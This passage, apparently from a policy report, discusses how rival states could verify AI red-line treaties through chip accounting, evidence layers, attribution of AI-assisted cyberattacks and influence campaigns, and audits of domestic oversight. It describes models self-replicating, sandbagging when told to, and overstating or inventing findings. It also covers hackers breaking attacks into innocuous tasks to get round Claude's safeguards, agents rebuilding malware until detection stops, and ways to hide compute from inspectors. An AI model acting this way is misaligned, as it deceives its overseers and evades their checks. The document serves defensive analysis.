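Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably resist such a duty most strongly. If they rely on AI, an enemy could use the locations of their chips to choose what to bomb or hack. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests research on data centers in containers, which inspectors could check and fit with monitoring equipment before the military moved them to secret locations.

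The Oxford researchers also consider delaying inspection. An agency could give its rival hashes of its records immediately, so that any later changes would be detectable, and open the records for inspection after an agreed time. This would protect current operations. But detection deters only if it comes in time to respond, and a six-month delay would be too long if a model could do its damage in an afternoon.

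Governments might prefer to exempt military systems. A state could then legally keep any forbidden model by moving the project from a company to its defense ministry, and its rival probably fears military models most. The Oxford researchers rate the verifiability of rules on AI inside weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. Almost any detail an inspection revealed about a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it, and a software update can change the weapon afterward.

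### Why the search comes down to chips

Inspectors can't realistically search a country for the model itself. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a drive that an officer could carry in a pocket. Nor can a state easily prove that it has no such file. The Oxford researchers note that a state can demonstrate an ability but has no comparably simple way to prove that it lacks one.

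Models need computing power to do anything, and Baker and colleagues argue that it is the easiest ingredient of AI to account for. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses. High-end AI chips, however, do little besides AI, and thousands of them need large buildings and a lot of power. The supply of chips is also finite, so the more of them a state can show are doing declared work, the fewer remain for anything else. To verify a ban on what models do, inspectors therefore have to account for all the chips that could train or run a model they haven't tested.

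This reasoning doesn't cover a forbidden model that a state may have trained before the accounting began, since a finished model in storage uses no chips.

### A worked example

Suppose a state declares a data center with 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the site has 24 million chip-hours. The state says it spent them all on one training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors recompute random pieces of the run to confirm that it took place, then work out how long it should have taken.

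Chips rarely run near their top speed, often because they are waiting for data. Baker and colleagues report that their utilization, the share of top speed that they achieve, can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and that large training runs commonly reach about 50 percent. At 50 percent, a chip performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run should have taken

3.6 × 10²⁵ / (1.8 × 10¹⁸) = 20 million chip-hours.

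Four million chip-hours are unaccounted for, enough for 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than the minimum estimated above for training the Llama model that copied itself in the Fudan experiment. But the state may not have hidden a training run. If its engineers achieved only 42 percent utilization, the declared run would account for almost all of the missing chip-hours.

| Utilization that inspectors assume | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours missing | Operations that could be hidden |
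|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 23.8 million | 0.2 million | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| 50% | 20.0 million | 4.0 million | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 60% | 16.7 million | 7.3 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

If inspectors assume a low speed, a cheating state with better engineers gets a secret reserve, but assuming a high speed leads them to accuse honest states. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help an honest developer reach the assumed speed, which would amount to giving technical assistance to a rival.

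Strict compute limits leave inspectors almost no room for error. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². To rule out a secret run above the higher limit at this one site, inspectors would have to know its real utilization to within about 1.2 percentage points.

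Inspectors can make a second estimate by multiplying the power a chip draws by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy, but that number depends on the type of work, the temperature and the age of the chip. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. A state could also use differences between machines to hide work. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B in a day, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. A state could claim that each server did its slower job, while each really did its faster one. It would then have done the 100 units of each job that it declared and another 100 of each in secret. Inspectors can prevent this by accepting only declarations that divide the work efficiently.

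If the sums still don't add up, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for an explanation, then test more samples, then request more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand that the state switch off the site while they investigate.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method that needs less arithmetic. Engineers would wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that goes in and out of a finished model, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. This would prevent secret training at the site but would do little to stop a secret model from running there. One eight-chip server can run a 70-billion-weight model. In 100 days it would use 19,200 chip-hours, or 0.08 percent of the site's total, which is too little for any accounting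 method described here to detect. The four million missing hours could run about 200 such servers for the same 100 days.

### Chips outside the accounts

The accounts also leave out chips that inspectors don't know about. To find these, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, while satellites struggle to find data centers that are underground or underwater. Developers are also increasingly able to spread one training run over several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips.

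Random checks could make tracking affordable. Suppose a register lists a million chips, and a state has moved 5,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors pick 600 chips at random and ask to see them, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. Each chip would need an identity number that is hard to forge, or the state could show them the same chip twice. The check would be worthwhile because 5,000 chips running at half speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

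This works only for chips on the register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023. If investigators could trace all but 1 percent of them, nearly 40,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for eight hidden sites. For chips already in circulation, Scher and colleagues would combine delivery records, compulsory reporting, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. States have been so reluctant to request challenge inspections for chemical weapons that investigators would probably have to rely mainly on the other sources.

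### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the more promising methods into six layers. They designed each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself if it worked fully.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure enough | Chips from a supplier the rival doesn't trust |
| Network taps | Early pilots | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
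| Power and other sensors | Simple meters exist, reliable analysis doesn't | Small projects fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Could start soon | Small, loyal teams |
| Interviews | Could start soon | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Hard to prove to others |

The chip layer relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record every job and sign the record, so that the owner couldn't leave one out. In a more ambitious version, a chip would slow down unless it regularly received a permit, so a hidden data center would soon become nearly useless. But whoever issued the permits could also cripple a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that each state could issue its own permits while the other watched. The chips would still have to resist tampering by their owners, which current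 ones probably can't.

Network taps copy samples of the data that machines exchange, and inspectors check whether the samples fit the declared work. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought states might design and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months. That looks optimistic now that Amodo has judged that tap installation is behind schedule. A tap between two servers also misses data that passes between chips inside one server. To capture that data, engineers would have to redesign components that manufacturers keep secret or build into the chip's package.

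Sensors would supply the power readings for the accounts. The most precise version might need one sensor per chip, or millions in all. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

The last three layers depend on people, and large AI projects involve many of them. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a forbidden project, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. If the state chose those 30 so carefully that each had only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 3 percent.

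Baker and colleagues work out how a whistleblower program could function in a country that watches its citizens. Every relevant employee would regularly visit an office guarded by the other state. All visits would last equally long, so their length wouldn't reveal who had talked. The employee could read the employer's declaration on a screen that neither government's representative could see, and say whether it was true. The program could also offer money or asylum. Rewards have worked domestically, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. But an engineer in a secret military project would be reporting to a rival power instead of their own government, which many would see as treason.

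The program could also look for people with rare skills, such as the experts in breaking hardware security whom a state would probably need to defeat the chip layer. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 such researchers, so a verifier could identify most of them and give them a chance to speak.

Interviews can catch people who are trying to reveal nothing, because people hiding something together have to keep their stories consistent. Governments would want to limit the questions to an agreed list, which would also make the answers easier to rehearse. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

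National intelligence is the only layer that needs no cooperation from the suspected state, so it is the most useful one for finding hidden sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, and other countries then have to take its word.

A state that hides from one layer can expose itself to another. A data center on the seabed might escape satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and their staff could reveal it. This is the strongest argument for using the layers together, though it is weaker for a small project, which may need no outside contractors. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

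### How soon could this work?

The Oxford researchers estimate that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. A crash program might cover a few key data centers in about a year, and wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. These estimates depend on political will, and this effort has hardly begun, since the 2026 pilots involve a few servers each.

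The same researchers are less hopeful about small or dispersed computing. They assume, as a precaution, that developers can train a large model across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. The most powerful graphics cards sold to gamers are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. Exempting these cards would make an agreement much easier to carry out but would leave a good deal of AI work unchecked.

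Rules on the use of models are harder to verify than rules on training. Training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but once a model's weights are public, someone can modify it slightly and run it on consumer hardware for thousands. The Oxford researchers add that even a little use might help someone create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of what people do with such models.

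### Red lines that small models can cross

Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only large-scale work, but they concede that a leading model may be dangerous even without large-scale use. Of the scheme's six layers, only chip features and network taps might detect small-scale use, because sensors are too imprecise and a small project involves too few people who could leak information.

Such a scheme would already miss some self-replication, since the Fudan models copied themselves on a single machine. It would also miss some deception, since even old open-weight models can underperform on purpose when told to. The red line on power seeking may be as hard to police, because Clarke and colleagues showed that a little further training can misalign a very small model. A model that weak probably couldn't gain much influence, but it could still cross a red line based on what a system tries to do.

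Weapons are harder to judge because AISI compared only leading models with novices. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A model that handles only biological data, for instance, can be far smaller than a chatbot.

Chip accounting would work better for cyberattacks at first. The models that took over the Zero Energy network came from a leading developer, and a secret attempt to train equally capable models would probably show up in the accounts. But running such a model takes far less computing power than training it and would be much easier to hide. Open-weight models also trail closed ones in cyber skills by only months, so within a year the operators of a small hidden site may be able to download a model that only a huge site could have trained.

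Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on computing power can hold back an ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to learn about the newest abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. Governments could buy more time by restricting chip production, at a high cost. Negotiators could also apply the red lines only to models above a certain size, so that the rules fit what inspectors can count. The two systems that copied themselves in the Fudan experiment might then be too small to be covered.

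## Can cyberattacks and influence campaigns prove a breach?

A hidden model worries a rival mainly because of what someone might do with it, and a cyberattack leaves evidence on the victim's own computers. The victim's government can study this evidence without inspecting anything in the suspected state. To use it as proof of a breach, investigators must first establish who carried out the operation and on whose behalf (attribution), then work out what part an AI system played.

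### From traces to a state

Investigators start with technical traces, such as malicious programs, the addresses of the servers that controlled them and records of commands. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by the American security company FireEye, lists clues that can point to the hackers' location, including language settings in the code, the hours when they worked and folder names left inside a finished program. A careful attacker can fake all of these, although FireEye's analysts thought that human error often gives the fakes away. They wrote that they never get a "smoking gun" and instead gather evidence over a long time, often discovering that two sets of attacks that seemed separate came from the same group.

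Investigators usually identify an operator only as a group with a code name. To find the sponsor, they ask who could fund the operation and who would want the stolen data. FireEye had strong indications that the 72 groups it tracked were based in China or otherwise supported Chinese interests, but it doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree. Chinese hackers included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. During a territorial dispute, volunteers might attack the same targets as the military, and outsiders could not tell the two apart.

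A state that sponsors hackers isn't automatically legally responsible for what they do. Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the actions of its own army and agencies, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for the actions of private hackers only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

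Courts have disagreed about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for the group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It didn't hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it saw no proof of effective control over the operations in question. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control of an organized group, but in 2007 the Court declined to use that test for state responsibility. Under the Court's test, a government that gives a hacking company money and tools but lets it choose its own targets would probably not be responsible for any particular attack.

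The standard of proof is also in dispute. In 1988 an American frigate struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and searchers found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched known Iranian ones. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called this evidence of Iran's responsibility "highly suggestive, but not conclusive." The Court expects "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges. But governments usually accuse and retaliate after a cyberattack without going to court, and they have no agreed standard of proof to meet.

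States also disagree on whether an accuser must show its evidence. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts with American and Chinese members concluded that such accusations "should be substantiated". Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that no law obliges a state to publish the information behind an attribution. A red-lines treaty could settle some of this in advance by setting a standard of proof. It could also make each state answer for every developer on its territory, so that an accuser would not have to prove the state controlled the developer.

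### What a red line adds

An ordinary hacking accusation only has to establish who sponsored the attack. For an AI red line, investigators must also ask whether an AI system acted with the autonomy the line forbids, and whose system it was. How much each question matters depends on the type of line.

| Type of line | Does it matter who ordered the attack? | Does it matter whose model it was? | What the AI must have done |
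|---|---|---|---|
| Use line | Yes | No | Taken part in the attack |
| Capability line | No | Yes | Carried out the attack by itself |
| Propensity line | Yes, because an order would be a defense | Yes | Attacked without anyone telling it to |

If a red line limits what a model can do, as the Beijing line on cyberattacks does, an attack by a criminal is as informative as one by an army, because either can show the model's capabilities. For a red line on how models are used, investigators need to trace who ordered the operation, but they don't need to know where the model came from.

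Suppose that investigators are 95 percent sure which group carried out an attack and 85 percent sure that, if so, a rival government directed it. They are then about 81 percent sure that the rival was responsible, which might well be enough for a government to accuse it publicly. Suppose they are also 80 percent sure that an AI system did the work by itself, and think it equally likely that the model was the rival's own or someone else's. The probability that the rival directed the attack and its own model carried it out autonomously is then about 32 percent. A government could therefore be confident that its rival had hacked it and still have weak evidence that the rival had a forbidden model.

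Propensity lines raise a further difficulty, because an attack may have no sponsor. The *Incident Report* describes attacks on real people during AISI's cyber test in July 2026. From a victim's network, those attacks could have looked like the work of the British government.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

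The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defenses. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, which looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to many copies of Claude. These copies mapped networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

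Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, but the share depends on what one counts. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database and a person took five to 20 minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together and so do the high ends, people supplied only about 3 to 5 percent of the working time. However, people made all the decisions to escalate.

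The Beijing line concerns systems able to attack "by themselves", so someone alleging a breach would cite the hours, while someone denying it would cite the approvals. Because the line is about capability, a better question is whether Claude could have continued without the approvals. One reason to doubt it is that, according to Anthropic's report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

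Anthropic's evidence of autonomy was the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. No person types that fast, but ordinary scanning software also runs without a person, so speed alone is evidence of automation, not judgment. Anthropic also noted that Claude received far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analyzing stolen material. Anthropic could see this because the hackers had to send every request through its servers. If they had run a model on their own machines, victims would have had to infer its role from traces in their networks.

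The evidence about the sponsor is much weaker. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attribution but did not disclose how it had identified the hackers. Anthropic didn't name the targets either, so outsiders couldn't ask the targets for evidence. On November 14, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence".

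That reply would be expected whether or not the accusation was true. Two months earlier, Spain and other countries had accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of attacking networks around the world and named three entities. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again replied that China opposes hacking, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025). Since Beijing denies accusations whether or not they are detailed, investigators learn almost nothing from its denial. Still, a neutral court could not have decided from the published evidence alone who sent the hackers. In September 2026, Anthropic itself used the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored" for the campaign.

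Other critics questioned how autonomous the campaign was. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said that it was not fully automated and that people still directed key parts of it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the hackers weren't inventing anything new. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the people behind such studies of scaring the public so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Two OpenAI models have now taken over a hardened test network without help, which undercuts doubts about what models can do but doesn't settle what Claude did in 2025. A company's commercial interest is also a good reason for a treaty to require outside review of its logs.

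Even if everything in Anthropic's report is correct, the campaign reveals very little about Chinese models, because it used an American one. It would show that a Chinese agency was willing to use AI for espionage, which would matter for a red line on use. Under a red line on capabilities, Anthropic would have the most to explain, because the campaign used its model.

### What 2026 adds

AI now weakens some of the clues that investigators rely on. FireEye's analysts asked which groups had the staff, money and skill for an operation, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal". The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them.

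Distinctive tools are also a weaker clue. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious programs and, if so, modified and rebuilt them until detection stopped. Programs that keep changing would be harder for investigators to link by matching code. Anthropic still linked the group to Russian state espionage, partly through its methods and targets, and noted that this agreed with public reports connecting it to the known hacking group Midnight Blizzard. AI doesn't change whose secrets a government wants, so the choice of targets is probably the most durable clue.

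A state's role can also be ambiguous, as in another of Anthropic's cases. Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organizations and scouted foreign government networks. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Thirteen of their AI agents collected public material on a schedule, including from American military sites, of the kind a state intelligence service would want. Yet when the operators broke into networks by hand, they attacked only victims inside China. Anthropic did not name a state sponsor. The students may have been working for an agency, hoping to impress one or pursuing a project of their own. China would be responsible under the test of instruction, direction or control only if they were working for an agency.

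Attackers also hide behind other people's accounts. A company that uses Claude in its software has a secret key, which Anthropic uses to identify and bill it. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month and mixed the traffic with the rightful owners' traffic, so the records pointed to those owners. In a different scheme, criminals advertised cheap access to Claude and secretly passed their customers' requests to another model. An attacker who bought access there wouldn't have known which model it was using, so investigators couldn't have learned it from a confession or the attacker's notes.

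On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available frameworks for running AI agents with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to other companies' models. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker would lack. The agency's warning therefore concerns speed, cost and persistence, and a victim would have trouble telling an AI agent from a busy human team.

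Open-weight models make it harder to trace an attack to a country. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that such models are now extremely useful for orchestrating attacks, and gives the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 as an example. If investigators found that an attack on an American bank had used Kimi, they would learn nothing about the attacker's nationality, since anyone can download the model. They would have some evidence of what Kimi can do, but they could get better evidence by testing it themselves.

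An attack provides the least evidence about the models a rival most wants to know about, which are those an agency runs in secret. No foreign company would hold the logs. A very sophisticated attack might suggest that such a model exists, but the agency could also have used a stolen API key, an open model with excellent scaffolding or a large team of people.

### Influence campaigns

None of the five Beijing red lines mentions persuasion. Covert influence is more likely to fall under a red line on how AI is used, such as a ban on AI systems that pass as human without disclosure, which the Global Call gives as an example. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies that close the accounts of people running such campaigns and publish what they found.

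In February 2026, OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI's investigators concluded from these reports that the effort was large and sustained. As in the espionage case, the proof came from an operator who typed secrets into a rival country's product. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the operator didn't rely on a single AI model, and OpenAI could see only what reached its own.

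Attributing a campaign to a state is difficult even when an AI company can read the prompts. With help from outside investigators, Anthropic linked an operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic to an influence organization under Russian foreign intelligence. But when it traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, it could not confirm who was paying. The sites took different political sides in different countries, and some signs pointed to customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work. If a state buys influence through an ordinary advertising agency, investigators may be able to identify the agency but not the state.

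The AI's role can also be small. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russians apparently controlled a fake research center through an invented persona. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mainly used it to write internal reports for a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the center published appeared to be original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians. This looks like a serious case of foreign interference, but it would hardly count as a breach of a rule against AI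 persuasion.

### Could anyone notice the effect?

An influence campaign may be harder to detect from its results than a nuclear test, because it may reach few people. Companies often grade a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Most of the content in Anthropic's nine cases drew little or no engagement. The network of fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but rated only Category Two. The radio operation reached Category Four because a real station broadcast it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated its Latin American case Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

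An influence campaign's reach doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured changes in opinion among 3,160 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

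A one-point shift in opinion is very hard to detect from outside. If opinion is evenly split, a government comparing polls from before and after a campaign would need about 39,000 people in each poll to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ordinary polls question about 1,000. If only a tenth of the population used the chatbot, a one-point shift among them would move national opinion by a tenth of a point, and each poll would need almost four million people. Even polls that large would not show what caused the shift.

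Elections give no clearer signal. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections, when campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is decent evidence against a large effect from the advertisements, but it can't rule out a one-point effect, because the polling error was about four times that size.

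An effect too small to notice could still decide a very close election, so negotiators can't treat it as harmless. They would do better to define the breach by the act, because investigators can sometimes prove that a state ran a covert campaign but almost never what it achieved. Testers could fairly easily have exposed the modified chatbot in the experiment by asking it about the policy hundreds of times and comparing its answers with those of the unmodified version. A state that controlled a popular chatbot could make this harder by slanting the answers only for selected users.

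### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

Governments have tried a rule on conduct in cyberspace before. On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for economic gain, or knowingly help others to do so. The agreement limited how the two governments used hacking, but it did not provide for inspections. It allowed espionage for national security, so a breach depended on the purpose of the theft.

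Nine months later the pledge appeared to be working. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was abiding by it. FireEye had found that break-ins by China-based groups fell by 90 percent in two years. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) put the monthly count at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

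The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, which makes it hard to credit the pledge. That date comes from FireEye's count of 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organizations. Break-ins dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. The company attributed the overall decline to Xi's reorganization of the military, his campaign against corruption, the public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the decline began. The pledge may have recorded a change that Beijing had already decided on.

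The count also includes only the break-ins FireEye saw, mostly in its customers' networks. If the company detected the same share of break-ins throughout, the fall from 70 to five means that activity dropped by 93 percent. If the hackers became more careful and FireEye's detection rate halved, activity dropped by 86 percent. If activity had not dropped at all, the hackers would have had to cut the detection rate by a factor of 14 to produce the same count. So the decline was probably real, though its cause and exact size are uncertain.

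Individual violations of the pledge were much harder to prove. Thirteen groups kept breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between the pledge and June 2016. FireEye lists ten entries from this period, covering companies in semiconductors, aerospace, healthcare and other industries. It saw hackers set up hidden access, steal passwords and package files for removal, but it doesn't report seeing trade secrets leave any of these networks after the pledge. Some of the files concerned navigation software or technology for military projects, which could have served China's armed forces as easily as its companies. FireEye's analysts wrote that they could not classify such thefts definitively without knowing how the thieves used the data.

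## Can a state rely on its rival's domestic oversight?

Cyberattacks and influence campaigns give a government evidence only after the harm, and this evidence rarely shows whose model was used. The government could instead examine how its rival polices its own developers. Each state would test and license the companies on its territory, and the other would check that this system works rather than run the models itself. For example, a Chinese official would want to know whether an American regulator had tested an unreleased American model, whether the test was serious, and whether a failure would have kept the model off the market.

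Relying on a rival's domestic oversight removes much of the secrecy problem, because the weights, training records and dangerous test questions stay in the country that already has them. But each side has to trust inspectors who answer to the other government.

Shih and colleagues describe three approaches, one of which is oversight, and their idea of turning goals into checkable claims works for regulators as well as models. The claim "the rival supervises its developers" is too vague to check, but an outsider could check whether a regulator keeps a register of every model above an agreed size, whether its own staff ran the agreed tests, and whether it has ever stopped a release.

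### Registration at home, an audit from abroad

The scientists who signed the Beijing red lines expected governments to enforce them mainly through domestic oversight. IDAIS called for immediate domestic registration, so that each government could see the most advanced systems within its borders and stop people from distributing or running dangerous ones. Developers would have to convince their own regulators that a system would not cross the lines. International auditors would then decide whether each country's rules met a global standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets.

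In Venice, IDAIS proposed an international body of domestic safety authorities to develop and audit regulation across countries. The body would first have every state adopt at least registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that trigger a response. It could later set standards for technical checks on how well each state enforces its rules. The signatories also wanted outside auditors to examine developers before deployment, with access to their staff, systems and records, and hoped that states would eventually recognize each other's safety frameworks.

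The threat to market access matters because it increases what a state loses if caught. In the earlier inspection game, a state that would gain 4 from a secret breach and lose 1 if exposed complied only when the probability of detection exceeded 0.8. If exposure also meant losing 5 in exports, the total loss would be 6, and the required probability would fall to 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.4.

That effect depends on what the state sells. A model that an intelligence agency keeps to itself earns no export revenue, although the country's companies could still lose markets if the model were exposed. Customs officers cannot keep out an open-weight model. Washington and Beijing already restrict each other's technology for many other reasons, so there may be little market access left to withdraw.

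### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed version of this plan is jurisdictional certification, a 2023 design for governing civilian AI. An International AI Organization would write standards together with regulators and companies. It would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether they had put the standards into law and whether their regulators could reliably enforce them. Certified countries would import only AI products whose supply chains ran entirely through other certified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified countries.

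The standards might require every country to license three things:

- the development of models that take more than, say, 10²⁴ operations to train;
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing power;
- data centers with more than, say, 1,000 specialized chips, whose operators would have to account for every chip they bought.

Treaties often depend on governments having the political will to punish violators. The design also addresses this weakness by requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate. Punishment would then be automatic unless a government deliberately acted to avoid it. The arrangement is still fragile, because the departure of one or two large markets could lead others to leave.

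Domestic regulators would limit what rivals learn, since foreign officials would see the regulators' procedures and not the models. The standards themselves would still reveal some information. For example, if an American company learned to train models ten times more efficiently, regulators would want to lower the licensing threshold to match, and every rival would learn of the discovery from the change.

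### Planes and plutonium

Jurisdictional certification is modeled on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits national aviation authorities, not airlines. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses foreign authorities itself. When it downgraded Mexico's authority in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the rating was restored in September 2023. China accepts foreign crew licenses only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

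The number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew more than a thousandfold. Better aircraft surely explain much of the improvement, but the oversight system also works because no government wants its own airliners to crash. But a state might gain a good deal from a forbidden hacking model.

Nuclear inspectors have more experience with governments that lie. The standard agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) require each state to keep accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors check these accounts and also take their own measurements and samples. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The national accounts were useful because outside inspectors could check them against physical evidence. The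 nearest equivalent for AI would be to repeat a random selection of the regulator's tests, perhaps on the sealed computers described earlier.

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared while its government ran a secret weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the agency began to consider information from national intelligence services, under strict rules to protect sources.

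Brazil and Argentina are the closest precedent for two rivals that check each other's oversight. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection. Their presidents visited each other's plants in 1987 and 1988, and in 1991 the two governments founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country's inspectors examine the other's sites. The IAEA signed an agreement with both countries and the joint agency that same year, and it draws on the agency's work but reaches its own conclusions.

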